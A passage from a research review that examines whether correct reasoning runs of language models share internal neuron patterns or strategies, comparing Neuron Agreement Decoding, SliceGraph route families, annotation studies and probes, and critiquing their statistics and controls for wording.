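Seven months before the SliceGraph study, Chen and colleagues, an overlapping group of researchers, introduced Neuron Agreement Decoding and reported that correct runs activate fewer distinct neurons than wrong runs and resemble one another more. Other researchers have found related agreement in sparse autoencoder features and in written steps. These findings are compatible with SliceGraph's, despite the apparent conflict, because correct runs can be closer to each other than wrong runs are and still fall into groups. Most of them are also weaker evidence about shared routes than they first appear.

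### Fewer neurons and closer sets

Chen and colleagues sampled 64 runs of Qwen3-4B-Thinking on each AIME24 problem and used the scoring rule described earlier to identify the set of active neurons in each run. Correct runs had much smaller sets than wrong runs. Longer runs tend to have larger sets, but correct runs still had smaller ones when compared with wrong runs at the same number of tokens. Chen and colleagues suggest that wrong runs keep switching strategy and activate new neurons each time.

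*Tracing the Traces* (2025) offers some evidence that correct runs agree with one another. It follows a model's internal states through a run and reports that these states move around more in total in wrong runs, and head more directly towards their final state in correct runs. But two correct runs could both be direct and still take different paths.

Using fewer neurons is not always better. In *NEX*, Chen and colleagues compared 19 versions of Qwen3-4B, most of them blends of the Instruct and Thinking models. Accuracy was highest at about 11.6 exploratory passages per run and was lower with more or fewer. The study compared different models rather than runs of one model, but it suggests that too little exploration also lowers accuracy.

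Correct runs agree more closely as measured by the Jaccard similarity of the whole-run sets. In plots for selected problems, the runs formed clusters, with correct runs near the centres and wrong ones at the edges. Part of this pattern follows from the difference in set size, so the findings on size and agreement are not independent. Suppose two correct runs have 10,000 neurons each and share 8,000, so their similarity is 8,000/12,000, or 0.67. A wrong run with 15,000 neurons could share just as many with either of them, but its similarity would be only 8,000/17,000, or 0.47.

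Correct runs also have the same final answer and often the same intermediate numbers, while wrong runs can end in many different answers. Neuron Agreement Decoding scores neurons by their support for the emitted token, so it is especially likely to pick up this difference. A fairer test would compare correct runs with runs that all give the same wrong answer.

### Choosing a run by agreement

Chen and colleagues turned these observations into four rules for choosing one of the 64 runs without looking at the answers:

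- **Nearest neighbours:** add up each run's similarities to the few runs most like it, and choose the run with the highest total.
- **Medoid:** do the same with the similarities to all the other runs.
- **Largest cluster:** group the runs with DBSCAN, an algorithm that looks for dense regions, and choose the medoid of the biggest group.
- **Fewest neurons:** choose the run with the smallest set.

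The table shows their accuracy on the 60 problems of AIME24 and AIME25:

| Method | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | DeepSeek 8B | Qwen3-4B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average single run | 74.6% | 70.6% | 51.7% |
| Majority vote | 86.7% | 78.3% | 66.7% |
| Nearest neighbours | 85.0% | 78.3% | 55.0% |
| Medoid | 81.7% | 75.0% | 55.0% |
| Largest cluster | 83.4% | 73.3% | 60.0% |
| Fewest neurons | 85.0% | 75.0% | 61.7% |

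The nearest-neighbour rule solved 51 problems for the Thinking model, one fewer than the vote and about six more than an average run. For the Instruct model it solved 33, compared with 40 for the vote and 31 for an average run. On GPQA, no rule beat the vote by more than one question out of 198.

Some of the gains could be luck, because each rule picks only one run per problem. If someone picked the Thinking model's runs at random, the number of correct picks would have a standard deviation of up to 3.4 problems. A gain of six is hard to explain by luck, but the Instruct model's gain of two could easily be chance.

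A rule can also do well just by picking a run from the majority. If 50 of 64 runs are correct and similarity even weakly tracks the answer, the medoid will usually be a correct run, whether the 50 runs used one method or five.

Unlike the vote, the agreement rules favour runs with similar neurons. If the correct runs split into groups, each group therefore gets less support from the others, which could explain why these rules do so much worse than the vote on the Instruct model. A similarity measure that mostly reflected wording could have the same effect.

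Chen and colleagues also applied the rules after only 32 tokens and let the model finish only the chosen run. On AIME, the Thinking model then scored between 80.0% and 81.7%, three or four problems above its average, a gain about as large as chance could produce. On GPQA, the DeepSeek model scored below its average with all three agreement rules. A run has barely started after 32 tokens, so any real signal there is unlikely to come from a shared solution method.

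In mathematics and science, choosing the run with the fewest neurons worked much better than choosing the one with the most, but on programming tasks that advantage shrank or reversed. Across three models and three programming benchmarks, the fewest-neurons rule did worse than an average run in seven of nine cases. The researchers suggest that code draws on broader knowledge and allows many valid solutions. They describe their method's gains on code as consistent, but the three agreement rules beat an average run in only 16 of 27 comparisons.

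### Agreement just before the answer

Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Consistency for Accurate and Coherent LLM Answer Aggregation*, use similar activations to adjust a vote. They group the runs by answer and give each answer $a$ the score

$$V_a = \lambda C_a + (1-\lambda)F_a$$

where $F_a$ is the share of runs that gave the answer and $C_a$ is the average similarity between the activations of those runs. With $\lambda = 0$, this is an ordinary vote. Suppose seven of 12 runs answer A, with an average similarity of 0.60, and five answer B, with an average of 0.80. At $\lambda = 0.5$, A scores 0.59 and B scores 0.61, so the minority answer wins.

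The activations come from one layer at one position, just before the model writes its answer choice. One version of the method compares the raw activations. Another first passes them through a sparse autoencoder, which represents them with about 100 active features out of more than 10,000. In the second version, two runs count as similar if the same features are active to similar degrees.

Jiang and colleagues tested four models with 2 to 27 billion parameters on four multiple-choice benchmarks, using 6 or 12 runs per question. In some conditions they reworded the instructions between runs. They chose $\lambda$ and the layer on half of the questions and measured accuracy on the other half, counting only questions where the runs disagreed. Both versions beat voting on average, the sparse version by 0.9 to 1.7 percentage points and the raw version by 0.8 to 1.8, depending on the model. The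 largest gain was 4.0 points, for the sparse version on one benchmark with Llama-3.1-8B and six runs. Gains over all questions would be smaller, since unanimous runs give the same answer under either method.

Much of this improvement doesn't require access to the model's activations. Another version used a separate language model to judge whether the text of one run implied the text of another, and it achieved about 60% to 76% of the sparse version's average gain.

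Similarity in sparse features seems to track coherence that a reader would recognise. When 12 runs divided almost evenly between two answers, Jiang and colleagues asked DeepSeek-R1 which group reasoned more coherently. It chose the group with the more similar sparse features in 82% to 99% of cases, depending on the model and benchmark, and the group with the more similar raw activations in 45% to 73%. Despite this closer match with DeepSeek-R1's judgments, using sparse features improved accuracy by about as much as using raw activations.

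The method also provides little evidence about routes, because it reads the activations at the end of each run. Two runs that are about to write "C" are likely to have similar states, even if one used algebra and the other eliminated the alternatives. High similarity may simply mean that the model is confident. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that a model can be confidently and systematically wrong, in which case the wrong runs would have consistent activations too.

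### Shared steps in the written reasoning

Some researchers look for agreement in the text instead. In *Correct Reasoning Paths Visit Shared Decision Pivots*, Cho, Zhang and colleagues (2025) propose that every correct solution to a problem must pass through a small set of checkpoints, called decision pivots, and that wrong solutions miss or contradict at least one. A pivot can be a keyword or a key logical step.

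To test this, they labelled the pivots for 500 questions and sampled each model repeatedly. On 85% to 96% of questions, at least one of ten samples mentioned the pivots. But if each sample had only a 20% chance of mentioning them, at least one in ten would do so 89% of the time. The test also didn't check the correct runs separately, so it can't show that every correct run visits the pivots.

Cho and colleagues also trained models on short solutions built around the pivots. Accuracy on LogiQA, a logic benchmark, rose from 42.0% to 50.4%, so the pivots are useful for training. Even if every correct solution shared a few pivots, the solutions could still take different routes between them.

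*Reasoning Consensus* (Parulekar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) maps both the steps that runs share and the alternatives. It uses 12 runs per question, three from each of four models. A language model breaks each run into steps and links every step to the premises it relies on. The software then merges steps that contain the same claim into one graph, which shows how many runs support each step.

The graph often contains several lines of reasoning that lead to the same answer. The best-supported line and a randomly chosen alternative line shared a median of 29% of their steps. A line can combine steps from several runs, and the researchers required the two lines to differ, so this figure does not measure the overlap between two runs. In pools of runs from a single model, which are closer to the SliceGraph setting, runs shared 36.9% of their steps on average.

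One physics question asks for the probability of a measurement result. Four runs scale the quantum state to length 1, take its inner product with another vector and square the result. Four others leave the state unscaled and divide two squared lengths, 2/6. Both calculations give 1/3, and Parulekar and colleagues treat their agreement as evidence for the answer. However, the calculations are similar and differ mainly in when they correct for the length of the state, so an error in the state itself would affect both.

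### Successful and failed runs of the same question

Comparing correct and incorrect runs across different questions can mislead, because easy questions supply more of the correct runs. To measure this problem, He, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories*, sampled 32 runs per question from four models on two mathematics benchmarks and a logic task. They then trained a classifier to predict whether a run would succeed, using the model's internal state 15% of the way through.

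The classifier's score is how often it ranked a successful run above a failed one, so chance is 0.5. Its average scores on the three benchmarks were between 0.66 and 0.72 when the two runs came from different questions. They fell to between 0.51 and 0.55 when both runs came from the same question, because the classifier had mostly learned to recognise easy questions.

*Neuron-Aware Active Few-Shot Learning for LLMs* (2026) has the same problem. It reports that accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice benchmark, falls as the number of distinct active neurons rises. But it compares different questions, so the trend could simply mean that hard questions activate more neurons. Neuron Agreement Decoding avoids this by comparing runs of the same question.

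He and colleagues then divided each run into a few stages. For each stage, they looked for a direction in the model's activations along which successful runs scored higher than failed runs of the same question. On new questions, the direction for the final stage ranked the successful run above the failed one 61% to 94% of the time, depending on the model and benchmark. Successful runs therefore have something in common that isn't specific to one problem. But the final stage is close to the answer, so the shared property could be confidence in a result rather than the way the model obtained it.

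The directions can also affect the outcome. Adding them to Llama-3.1-8B's activations during generation raised accuracy on grade-school word problems from 79.3% to 84.6%. This corrected 38.7% of the wrong runs and made 3.3% of the right ones wrong. Changing the first stage alone produced most of the gain, while changing the last two stages had no effect, even though late states were the easiest to classify.

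Each direction reduces a state with thousands of dimensions to one number, so two successful runs can both score highly on it and still differ in almost every other respect.

### How runs can agree and still split

A small invented example shows how the two findings fit together. Four correct runs, C1 to C4, and two wrong ones, W1 and W2, have these similarities:

| | C1 | C2 | C3 | C4 | W1 | W2 |
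|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **C1** | – | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| **C2** | 0.70 | – | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| **C3** | 0.30 | 0.30 | – | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| **C4** | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.70 | – | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| **W1** | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | – | 0.10 |
| **W2** | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 | – |

The correct runs have an average similarity of 0.43 to one another, while the two wrong runs have a similarity of 0.10. The medoid rule would choose a correct run because each correct run has a total similarity of 1.70, compared with 0.90 for each wrong run.

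Yet the correct runs also form two pairs, C1–C2 and C3–C4. Splitting them this way gives a modularity of 0.04, compared with 0 for a single family, so SliceGraph's final clustering step would put the two pairs in separate families. Four of the six possible pairings of correct runs would then be between families, a cross-family rate of 67%. Even the runs in these four pairings, with a similarity of 0.30, are more alike than the wrong runs.

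The actual studies differ from each other more than this example shows, because they measure similarity differently. Neuron Agreement Decoding compares whole runs. In the SliceGraph paper, Chen and colleagues call this too coarse, because two runs can share a long stretch of reasoning and then diverge at one point. If they differ only in the last fifth, their whole-run sets may still be nearly identical. SliceGraph can put the shared stretch and the two endings in separate blocks.

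Differences in weighting increase the contrast. Neuron Agreement Decoding counts every neuron in a set equally, so the many neurons that most runs share can dominate the comparison. SliceGraph gives rare blocks extra weight, which can make the same two runs look less similar.

Neuron Agreement Decoding compares correct runs with wrong ones, while SliceGraph compares correct runs only with each other. Neither shows whether correct runs agree more than runs that share a wrong answer. A researcher could settle this with the existing recordings by comparing slices among correct runs, among runs that share a wrong answer, and between runs with different answers.

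Parulekar and colleagues made a similar comparison using written steps, subtracting the overlap among runs with the leading wrong answer from the overlap among runs with the correct answer. The difference was only 0.8 percentage points on questions where their method and voting were both right or both wrong. It was 8.4 points where only their method was right and −6.4 points where only voting was right. These larger gaps are unsurprising because the method favours answers whose runs share steps. The small gap elsewhere suggests that runs sharing a wrong answer can agree almost as closely as correct runs, at least in their written steps.

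## Whether the groups match strategies a reader would name

Runs in the same route family visit similar blocks, but they may not share a method that a mathematician would recognise. Chen and colleagues tested this with two studies, one on slices and one on whole runs. Two annotators from outside the project, both experienced in mathematical reasoning and in reading model output, judged pairs of texts. They did not know the hypothesis or which pairs came from the same group.

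### Slices from the same block

The slice study used 72 pairs of slices. In 36 of them, both slices came from the same block but from different runs, at positions as close together as possible. The other 36 were control pairs with slices from different blocks, matched for length, position and whether the runs were correct. The annotators judged whether the two slices in each pair showed the same reasoning operation.

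Annotator A's answers matched the block labels on 88.9% of the pairs and annotator B's on 90.3%. The two annotators disagreed on only two of the 71 pairs where both gave a definite answer. In one AIME24 example, the model was finalising the answer in both slices from the same block and solving a quadratic equation in the control. Blocks therefore usually group passages that a reader would describe the same way.

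The study is less informative about whether one reasoning step can be spread over several blocks. Such duplicates make two runs look less alike when they take the same step in different blocks. Annotator A disagreed with the block labels on eight pairs, so at most eight of the 36 controls looked like the same operation. But each control tests only one of many possible pairings. If every block in an average cell of about 50 had two duplicates, a randomly chosen control block would be one of them only 4% of the time, so the 36 controls would include about one or two. Matching on position probably raises that number, but the test could still miss many duplicates.

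Chen and colleagues also had the annotators compare neighbouring slices at 36 branch points, the slices where two blocks meet, and at 36 matched places elsewhere. Annotator B found no change of strategy at any of the matched places. An annotator who never reported a change would get the same result, and the researchers give no corresponding figure for the branch points.

### Runs from the same family

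For the second study, Chen and colleagues chose eight cells that covered all three main models and included problems from AIME24, HMMT25 and GPQA. Each cell had at least four families, at least five branch points and an accuracy between 40% and 80%. They made 77 pairs from 102 correct runs, and the annotators judged whether the two runs in each pair used the same high-level strategy.

The annotators read at most 15,000 characters of each run, with 5,000 each from the beginning, middle and end. At three or four characters per token, this is less than half of an average run, so they could have missed a change of method in the omitted parts.

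Annotator A gave these judgments:

| Judgment | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| Same strategy | 34 | 11 |
| Different strategy | 2 | 10 |
| Uncertain | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 46 | 31 |

Without the uncertain pairs, 94.4% of same-family pairs shared a strategy, compared with 52.4% of cross-family pairs. Family membership therefore gives some information about strategy. If it were irrelevant and the pairs were independent, a gap this large would occur less than one time in a thousand. But the pairs come from only eight problems, so they are not fully independent.

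Only 10 of the 21 decided cross-family pairs used different strategies. Chen and colleagues conclude that families capture finer differences than high-level strategy, and they claim only that runs within a family share a strategy. In their cross-family example from HMMT25, one run starts with numerical work and the other with theory. Readers would disagree about whether these are two strategies or one strategy carried out in a different order.

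The 94.4% figure can't show that the finer differences are meaningful. A method that correctly separated two strategies and then divided each into five groups at random would still score 100%, because every pair within a group would share a strategy.

The judgments themselves are also somewhat unstable. When annotator A reviewed the pairs again, the two sets of answers had a Cohen's kappa of 0.65. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance:

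$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed share of matching answers and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. Between the two annotators, kappa was 0.74 on cross-family pairs, where they agreed on 27 of 30. Over the whole study, both gave a definite answer on 55 pairs and agreed on 45. Most of their ten disagreements must therefore concern same-family pairs. Since annotator A judged only two of those to be different, annotator B probably found less agreement within families than 94.4%.

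### About a third of correct pairs

Combining the family study with the cross-family rate gives a rough estimate of how often two correct runs differ in strategy. The SliceGraph paper does not make this calculation:

$$0.766 \times \frac{10}{21} \approx 0.36$$

About three-quarters of correct pairs fall into different families, but only about a third of all correct pairs would use strategies that a reader would call different. That third includes the few same-family pairs with different strategies, which would add about one percentage point.

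The estimate is very uncertain. With 10 of 21 pairs, the 95% interval for the share that differ runs from about 28% to 68%, which would put the overall figure between 22% and 52%. It also depends on how the ten uncertain pairs count:

| Treatment of uncertain pairs | Cross-family pairs that differ | All correct pairs that differ |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 48% | 36% |
| Counted as the same strategy | 32% | 25% |
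| Counted as different strategies | 65% | 49% |

The instructions are a reason to prefer the second row. Annotators were told to answer "uncertain" only when two runs shared a framework but carried it out in materially different ways. If they followed this rule, a reader who defines strategy by the general framework would count the "uncertain" pairs as the same.

The eight cells also have more families than average. The researchers took two runs per family, so the 102 runs came from 51 families, or about 6.4 per cell, compared with 4.66 across the whole study. Problems that split into more families might have more real strategies, or SliceGraph might divide their strategies more finely, so the bias could go in either direction.

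Lowering the clustering resolution from 1.0 to 0.5 also brings the cross-family rate down to 36.5%. This may be a coincidence, because separating different pairs could produce the same overall rate. Chen and colleagues could check by reassigning the 77 annotated pairs to families at the lower resolution. If the coarser families match strategies better, most of the 11 cross-family pairs with the same strategy should now fall within one family, while the 10 with different strategies should remain split across families.

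### Where one strategy ends and another begins

An independent study also suggests that SliceGraph finds more families than there are strategies. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, used GPT-5.2 to group correct solutions to competition-style problems by approach. They treated two solutions as separate approaches if they differed meaningfully in mathematical tools, problem setup, or point of view, such as coordinates instead of classical geometry.

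Lee and colleagues found that 16 correct solutions covered between 1.5 and 2.3 approaches on average, depending on the model and its training. SliceGraph found 4.4 families among 16 correct runs. The two studies used different models and problems, but Lee and colleagues kept only problems with at least three known approaches, which should have raised their count.

Two approaches can produce an estimate of one third. If 13 of 16 runs use one approach and three use the other, 39 of the 120 possible pairs of runs differ, or about 33%.

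Labels for whether two solutions use the same strategy are reliable in clear cases but not in borderline ones. Lee and colleagues collected two human labels for each of 80 pairs of solutions, and the two labels matched on 80% of the pairs. GPT-5.2's labels matched the final human labels on 85%, including 62 of the 64 pairs on which the annotators had agreed but only six of the 16 that the researchers had to settle themselves.

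A more explicit definition may help. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) defines a strategy as a shared mathematical plan, invariant, decomposition or substitution, regardless of wording or notation. Two annotators who applied this definition to 600 pairs reached a kappa of 0.82. The same study found that about 7% of solutions with correct answers were not logically sound, so some pairs of "correct" runs include a run with no valid method to compare.

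The judge's instructions also determine how broad a strategy is. *Rewarding the Rare* (2026) instructs its judge model to separate solutions only when their overarching strategies are completely distinct, and to ignore differences in substeps. For the sum from 1 to 20, a judge following these instructions would probably group the pairing run with the formula run. A judge using Lee and colleagues' definition could separate them, because quoting a formula and pairing numbers are different mathematical tools.

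Abandoned attempts cause another mismatch. *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure* (2026) asks a language model to summarise only the approach that a solution finally uses, then groups the summaries. SliceGraph also counts false starts, so two runs that reach the same final method after different false starts would share a strategy under that prompt but could fall into different families. This might explain some of the 11 cross-family pairs that annotator A judged to be the same.

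Even with the false starts removed, GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 grouped the same summaries somewhat differently. The adjusted Rand index between their groupings was 0.72. This index is 1 for identical groupings and averages 0 for random ones.

Some runs don't have a single strategy. In one project on text-based strategy graphs, researchers sampled 1,000 runs per prompt and gave about 100 of them to a strong language model, which listed the strategies and typical keywords for each. They then used the keywords to label the steps in every run. One question was how many binary digits are needed to write the base-16 number 66666. The runs either converted the number to decimal and compared it with powers of two, or counted four binary digits for each base-16 digit and dropped the leading zero.

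Many runs went back and forth between these two strategies, often to check earlier work, and one switched four times. Labelling such a run by its final method leaves out the switching, and SliceGraph's unordered set of blocks would not show the order in which the strategies were used.

### Grouping solutions to different problems

Goudarzi and colleagues provide broader evidence that internal activity reflects the solution method, although they compared solutions to different problems. They gave eight open-weight models the same 3,800 problems from five sources, ranging from computer-generated exercises to competition questions. For each model and source, they grouped the solutions by each module's average activity and importance. They used k-means, an algorithm that divides points into a chosen number of compact clusters, and obtained 225 clusters averaging 135 solutions each.

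For all 40 combinations of model and source, the clusters were more compact than any of 200 random groupings of the same sizes. This is weak evidence, because k-means would produce more compact groups than random grouping even on data with no distinct clusters.

The researchers therefore had two language models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, read the five solutions nearest the centre of each cluster and try to name a shared approach. A cluster counted as coherent if at least four of the five solutions followed the named approach and the name did more than repeat the topic. Claude found 82% of the clusters coherent and GPT-5.4 found 77%. For control sets of five solutions drawn at random from other clusters of the same model and source, the figures were 6% and 11%.

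The gap is large, but the comparison favours the real clusters. The five solutions from each real cluster were chosen for being close to its centre, while each control set could mix solutions from several clusters. Five central examples are also weak evidence about the other 130 or so solutions in an average cluster.

To see whether vocabulary could produce the same groups, Goudarzi and colleagues clustered the solutions again by word frequency. In 81.8% of these text clusters, more than 70% of the solutions came from one topic. The same was true of only 36.9% of the activation clusters, or 22.0% without the one source that has a single topic label.

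The activation clusters therefore don't simply reproduce the word-frequency clusters. But this comparison measures topic, so it doesn't show that the word-frequency clusters were worse at grouping by approach. It also has limited relevance to repeated runs of one problem, because those runs all share a topic and the main influence on the word-frequency clusters would be absent.

### Asking for another approach

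Goudarzi and colleagues also tested whether changing the approach moves a solution to another cluster. For 50 problems, they wrote 100 paraphrases and 130 prompts that requested particular approaches. The shift rate is the share of problems whose approach prompts led to solutions in at least two clusters. Paraphrase stability is the share of paraphrases whose solutions stayed in the original prompt's cluster.

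These measures are hard to compare directly, because a problem counts as shifted if even one of its approach prompts lands in a different cluster from the others. If each paraphrase stays with probability $q$, independently of the others, three paraphrases will all stay with probability $q^3$. Three approach prompts that behaved just like paraphrases could therefore produce a shift rate of up to $1-q^3$. The last column below gives this limit, which is not in the paper:

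| Model | Shift rate | Paraphrase stability | Limit if approach prompts acted like paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.41 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.53 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.45 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.96 | 0.48 | 0.89 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.56 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
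| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.63 |

The shift rate exceeds the limit in all eight models, which supports the claim that the clusters respond to approach. The limit is slightly too high, since each problem had 2.6 approach prompts on average, not three. Still, the effect is clear in Ministral-8B but much less so in Qwen2.5-1.5B. With at most 50 problems per model, differences of a few points could easily be due to chance. Mistral-7B's clusters are also very sensitive to wording, since more than half of its paraphrases changed cluster.

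The researchers generated only one greedy solution per prompt, so they had to change the prompt to change the approach. Their experiment shows that different requested methods can produce different internal signatures, but not whether 64 runs sampled from one prompt differ in method. Someone could test this by applying the same recording and clustering to SliceGraph's runs and asking annotators to label each run's strategy.

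### Reading a strategy from hidden states

A probe tests more directly whether a model's internal state contains information about strategy. It is a simple classifier trained to predict a property, such as the strategy a run will use, from the model's activations. Pang and Wang (2026), in *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, used one on a task that gives a model a function's code and an output string of digits, and asks for several inputs that produce that string. A run can work backwards from the output to derive an input, or go through complete guesses and check each one.

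One version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained only on functions where several inputs can give the same output. On new and mostly harder problems, the probe could predict this version's strategy at the start of its reasoning, before it had analysed the function. A second version was trained on both these functions and functions with a single correct input, and its strategy became predictable only after it had discussed the function.

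Some functions and test sets lead to enumeration more often than others, so Pang and Wang used a strict null control in which they shuffled the strategy labels only among prompts with the same function and test set. A probe still scored 76%, compared with 50% when they shuffled all the labels together. A probe can therefore reach 76% from the type of problem alone.

This result concerns different prompts. Runs of the same prompt start from the same internal state, so no probe of that state could predict which of 64 runs will derive and which will enumerate. At best, it could estimate how often the model will use each strategy on that prompt.

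A run's later states can contain information about the choice it has made. Altabaa and Lafferty (2026), in *Uncovering Latent Reasoning Strategies in Language Models*, studied tasks such as sorting and finding a path through a grid, where software can identify the strategy from the written solution. They decoded the strategy from a model's hidden states without first training the model to separate strategies. They also require a useful strategy label to keep its meaning across related problems. SliceGraph does not require this, since it does not connect families in one cell with families in another.

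Fang, Shen and colleagues (2026) come closer to SliceGraph's setting in *Answer Probing-Guided Search for Diverse Solution Exploration of LLMs* because they compared repeated runs of the same problem. They sampled 512 responses from Qwen3-8B for each of 204 problems from the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers with arithmetic to make 24. They grouped the solutions by their underlying arithmetic, so 7 × 5 − 10 − 1 and 7 × 5 − (10 + 1) counted as the same.

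They then measured how often two responses with the same solution were more similar than two with different solutions. Chance is 0.5:

| What they compared | Text embeddings | Hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| Whole response | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| Final answer only | 0.95 | 0.92 |

Hidden states averaged over a whole response barely separated the solutions and did no better than text. SliceGraph might do better because it compares individual slices instead of averaging over the run. But the high scores for the final answer don't apply to its setting. In the Game of 24, the final answer is the arithmetic expression itself, so different solutions end in different text. All the correct runs in a SliceGraph cell end in the same answer, so only the working before it can distinguish their strategies.

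## Whether the clusters track computation or wording

The pairing run and the prose run use the same method to find the sum from 1 to 20, but one is written in equations and the other in sentences. If most of the neurons in a slice's key set respond to symbols or particular words, SliceGraph will separate the two runs. It could then report different wordings of one method as separate route families.

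### Shared words and shared meanings

Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, measured how much of the overlap between active neurons comes from words and how much from meanings. They took sentences from SemCor, a collection of English texts in which annotators marked the sense of each word, and chose 407 nouns and verbs with two clearly different senses. They then compared four kinds of sentence pair:

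| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| **Same word** | "bank" as a lender, twice | "bank" as a lender and as a riverside |
| **Different word** | a word and its synonym | two unrelated words |

They recorded the MLP activations at the chosen word in each sentence, in nine models with 110 million to 70 billion parameters. In all nine, two sentences that used the same word in different senses had more similar activations than two that used different words with the same meaning. The same was true when they measured the overlap between sets of active neurons by Jaccard similarity. These sets were much larger than SliceGraph's, however, because their threshold was the sentence's median activation, so half of all neurons counted as active.

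They summarise the difference in a lexical contribution ratio:

$$R_{\text{lex}} = \frac{M_{\text{same word only}} - M_{\text{same meaning only}}}{M_{\text{both the same}} - M_{\text{neither the same}}}$$

Here $M$ is the average similarity for one kind of pair. A ratio above 0 means that a shared word adds more similarity than a shared meaning. The size is easier to interpret if the two contributions simply add up. If a shared word adds $w$ and a shared meaning adds $m$, the ratio is $(w-m)/(w+m)$, so a ratio of 0.5 means that the word contributes three times as much as the meaning. The last column below uses this conversion, which is not in the paper:

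| Model and layer | Ratio | Word's contribution relative to meaning's |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, first layer | 0.74 | 6.5 times |
| GPT-2, last layer | 0.29 | 1.8 times |
| LLaMA-2-13B, first layer | 0.91 | 21 times |
| LLaMA-2-13B, lowest value | 0.25 | 1.7 times |
| LLaMA-2-70B, average over layers | 0.45 | 2.6 times |

The effect of word form therefore shrinks with depth but doesn't disappear. The conversion is only approximate. Ait Hou and Hwa report departures from simple addition of less than 0.04, but the difference between the two middle conditions in the 70B model is only 0.041.

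SliceGraph pools neurons from all layers, including the early ones where word form matters most. But the word-form study compared single words in unrelated sentences, whereas a slice adds up activity over 256 tokens. All the slices in a cell also concern the same problem and share many of its names and numbers. Differences in wording may average out over a slice, or they may add up if one run uses equations throughout and another uses prose. The study establishes the risk but doesn't measure SliceGraph's error.

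Changing the script has an even stronger effect on some neurons. In *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) converted sentences in languages such as Hindi to Latin letters. They looked at neurons and sparse autoencoder features that respond mainly to one language. In Llama-3.2-1B, the sets for the original and converted sentences typically had a Jaccard similarity below 0.3. When they kept the script but shuffled the words within each sentence, which destroys much of the meaning, the similarity often exceeded 0.7 for languages with distinctive scripts.

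Verma and colleagues selected units that distinguish languages, so these figures don't apply to all active neurons. Still, shuffling the words in a slice would be a simple test for SliceGraph. If most of the slice's key set stayed the same, the keys would mainly reflect vocabulary.

### Why sentence embeddings don't settle the question

When Chen and colleagues replaced the neuron sets with sentence embeddings, almost no cells produced a usable graph, so topic and general meaning are not enough to build one. A graph based on exact words is still possible, because sentence embeddings discard much of the wording. The result therefore doesn't show that the neuron sets contain more than the text does.

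The sum from 1 to 20 shows the difference. Suppose three runs contain these lines:

- The pairing run writes "10 × 21 = 210".
- The prose run writes "ten couples that each make twenty-one".
- The formula run writes "20 × 21 / 2 = 210".

An embedding might place all three close together, because they all concern the same total. If each number, symbol and word counts as one item, the pairing and formula lines share four of eight distinct items, a Jaccard similarity of 0.50, while the pairing and prose lines share none. A graph built from shared items would link the pairing run to the formula run, which uses a different strategy, and separate it from the prose run, which uses the same one. A neuron graph that mainly followed wording would group the runs incorrectly in the same way.

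None of Chen and colleagues' null controls tests token overlap, paraphrase or translation. The direct control for wording is to build SliceGraph's graph from the text, describe each slice by its set of distinct tokens or short phrases, and leave the later steps unchanged.

The annotation of slices doesn't show whether the clusters track computation or wording, because the researchers did not match the control pairs for shared words. If two slices both contain "let me double-check", annotators may recognise the same operation from that phrase, and the same neurons may respond to it.

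### Evidence that hidden states contain more than words

In *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought*, Jeong, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested several explanations based on wording. They had GPT-5 divide correct solutions into short spans and label each with one of eight operations, such as recalling a formula, making a deduction or doing arithmetic. They then trained a probe to predict the operation from a model's hidden states and tested it on spans not used in training.

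For Qwen3-8B, the probe ranked a span with a given operation above a span without it 93.7% of the time, averaged over the eight operations. Chance is 50%. A classifier that used only the words in the span scored 84.9%, and one that used only the span's position in the solution scored 71.8%. The hidden states therefore predict the operation better than the words alone, though the words already predict it well.

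The researchers also tested the probe on spans that contained vocabulary typical of a different operation, and it still scored 91.9%. They then compared each span with two others, one with similar words but a different operation and one with the same operation but different words. The typical result favoured the span with the same operation in all eight cases, and the confidence interval excluded zero in five.

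The hidden states have an advantage in this comparison because attention brings in information from earlier text, while the word-based classifier uses only the span. A classifier that also used the preceding few sentences might close some of the gap. The labels are also imperfect, since GPT-5 agreed with the majority of human annotators on 64 of 84 spans.

The results still make it likely that hidden states contain more than wording. They don't show that SliceGraph uses this other information, because the probe learned from labelled examples which directions distinguish the operations. SliceGraph has no labels and gives every neuron in a set the same weight. If 50 neurons in a set reflected the operation and 450 reflected vocabulary, a trained probe could rely on the 50, but Jaccard similarity would depend mostly on the 450.

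### Replacing neurons with learned features

Sparse autoencoder features are an obvious candidate for a better description of a slice, because they are meant to separate the unrelated things that a single neuron responds to. A common version, the Top-K autoencoder, takes a list of activations $x$ and computes

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{enc}})\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

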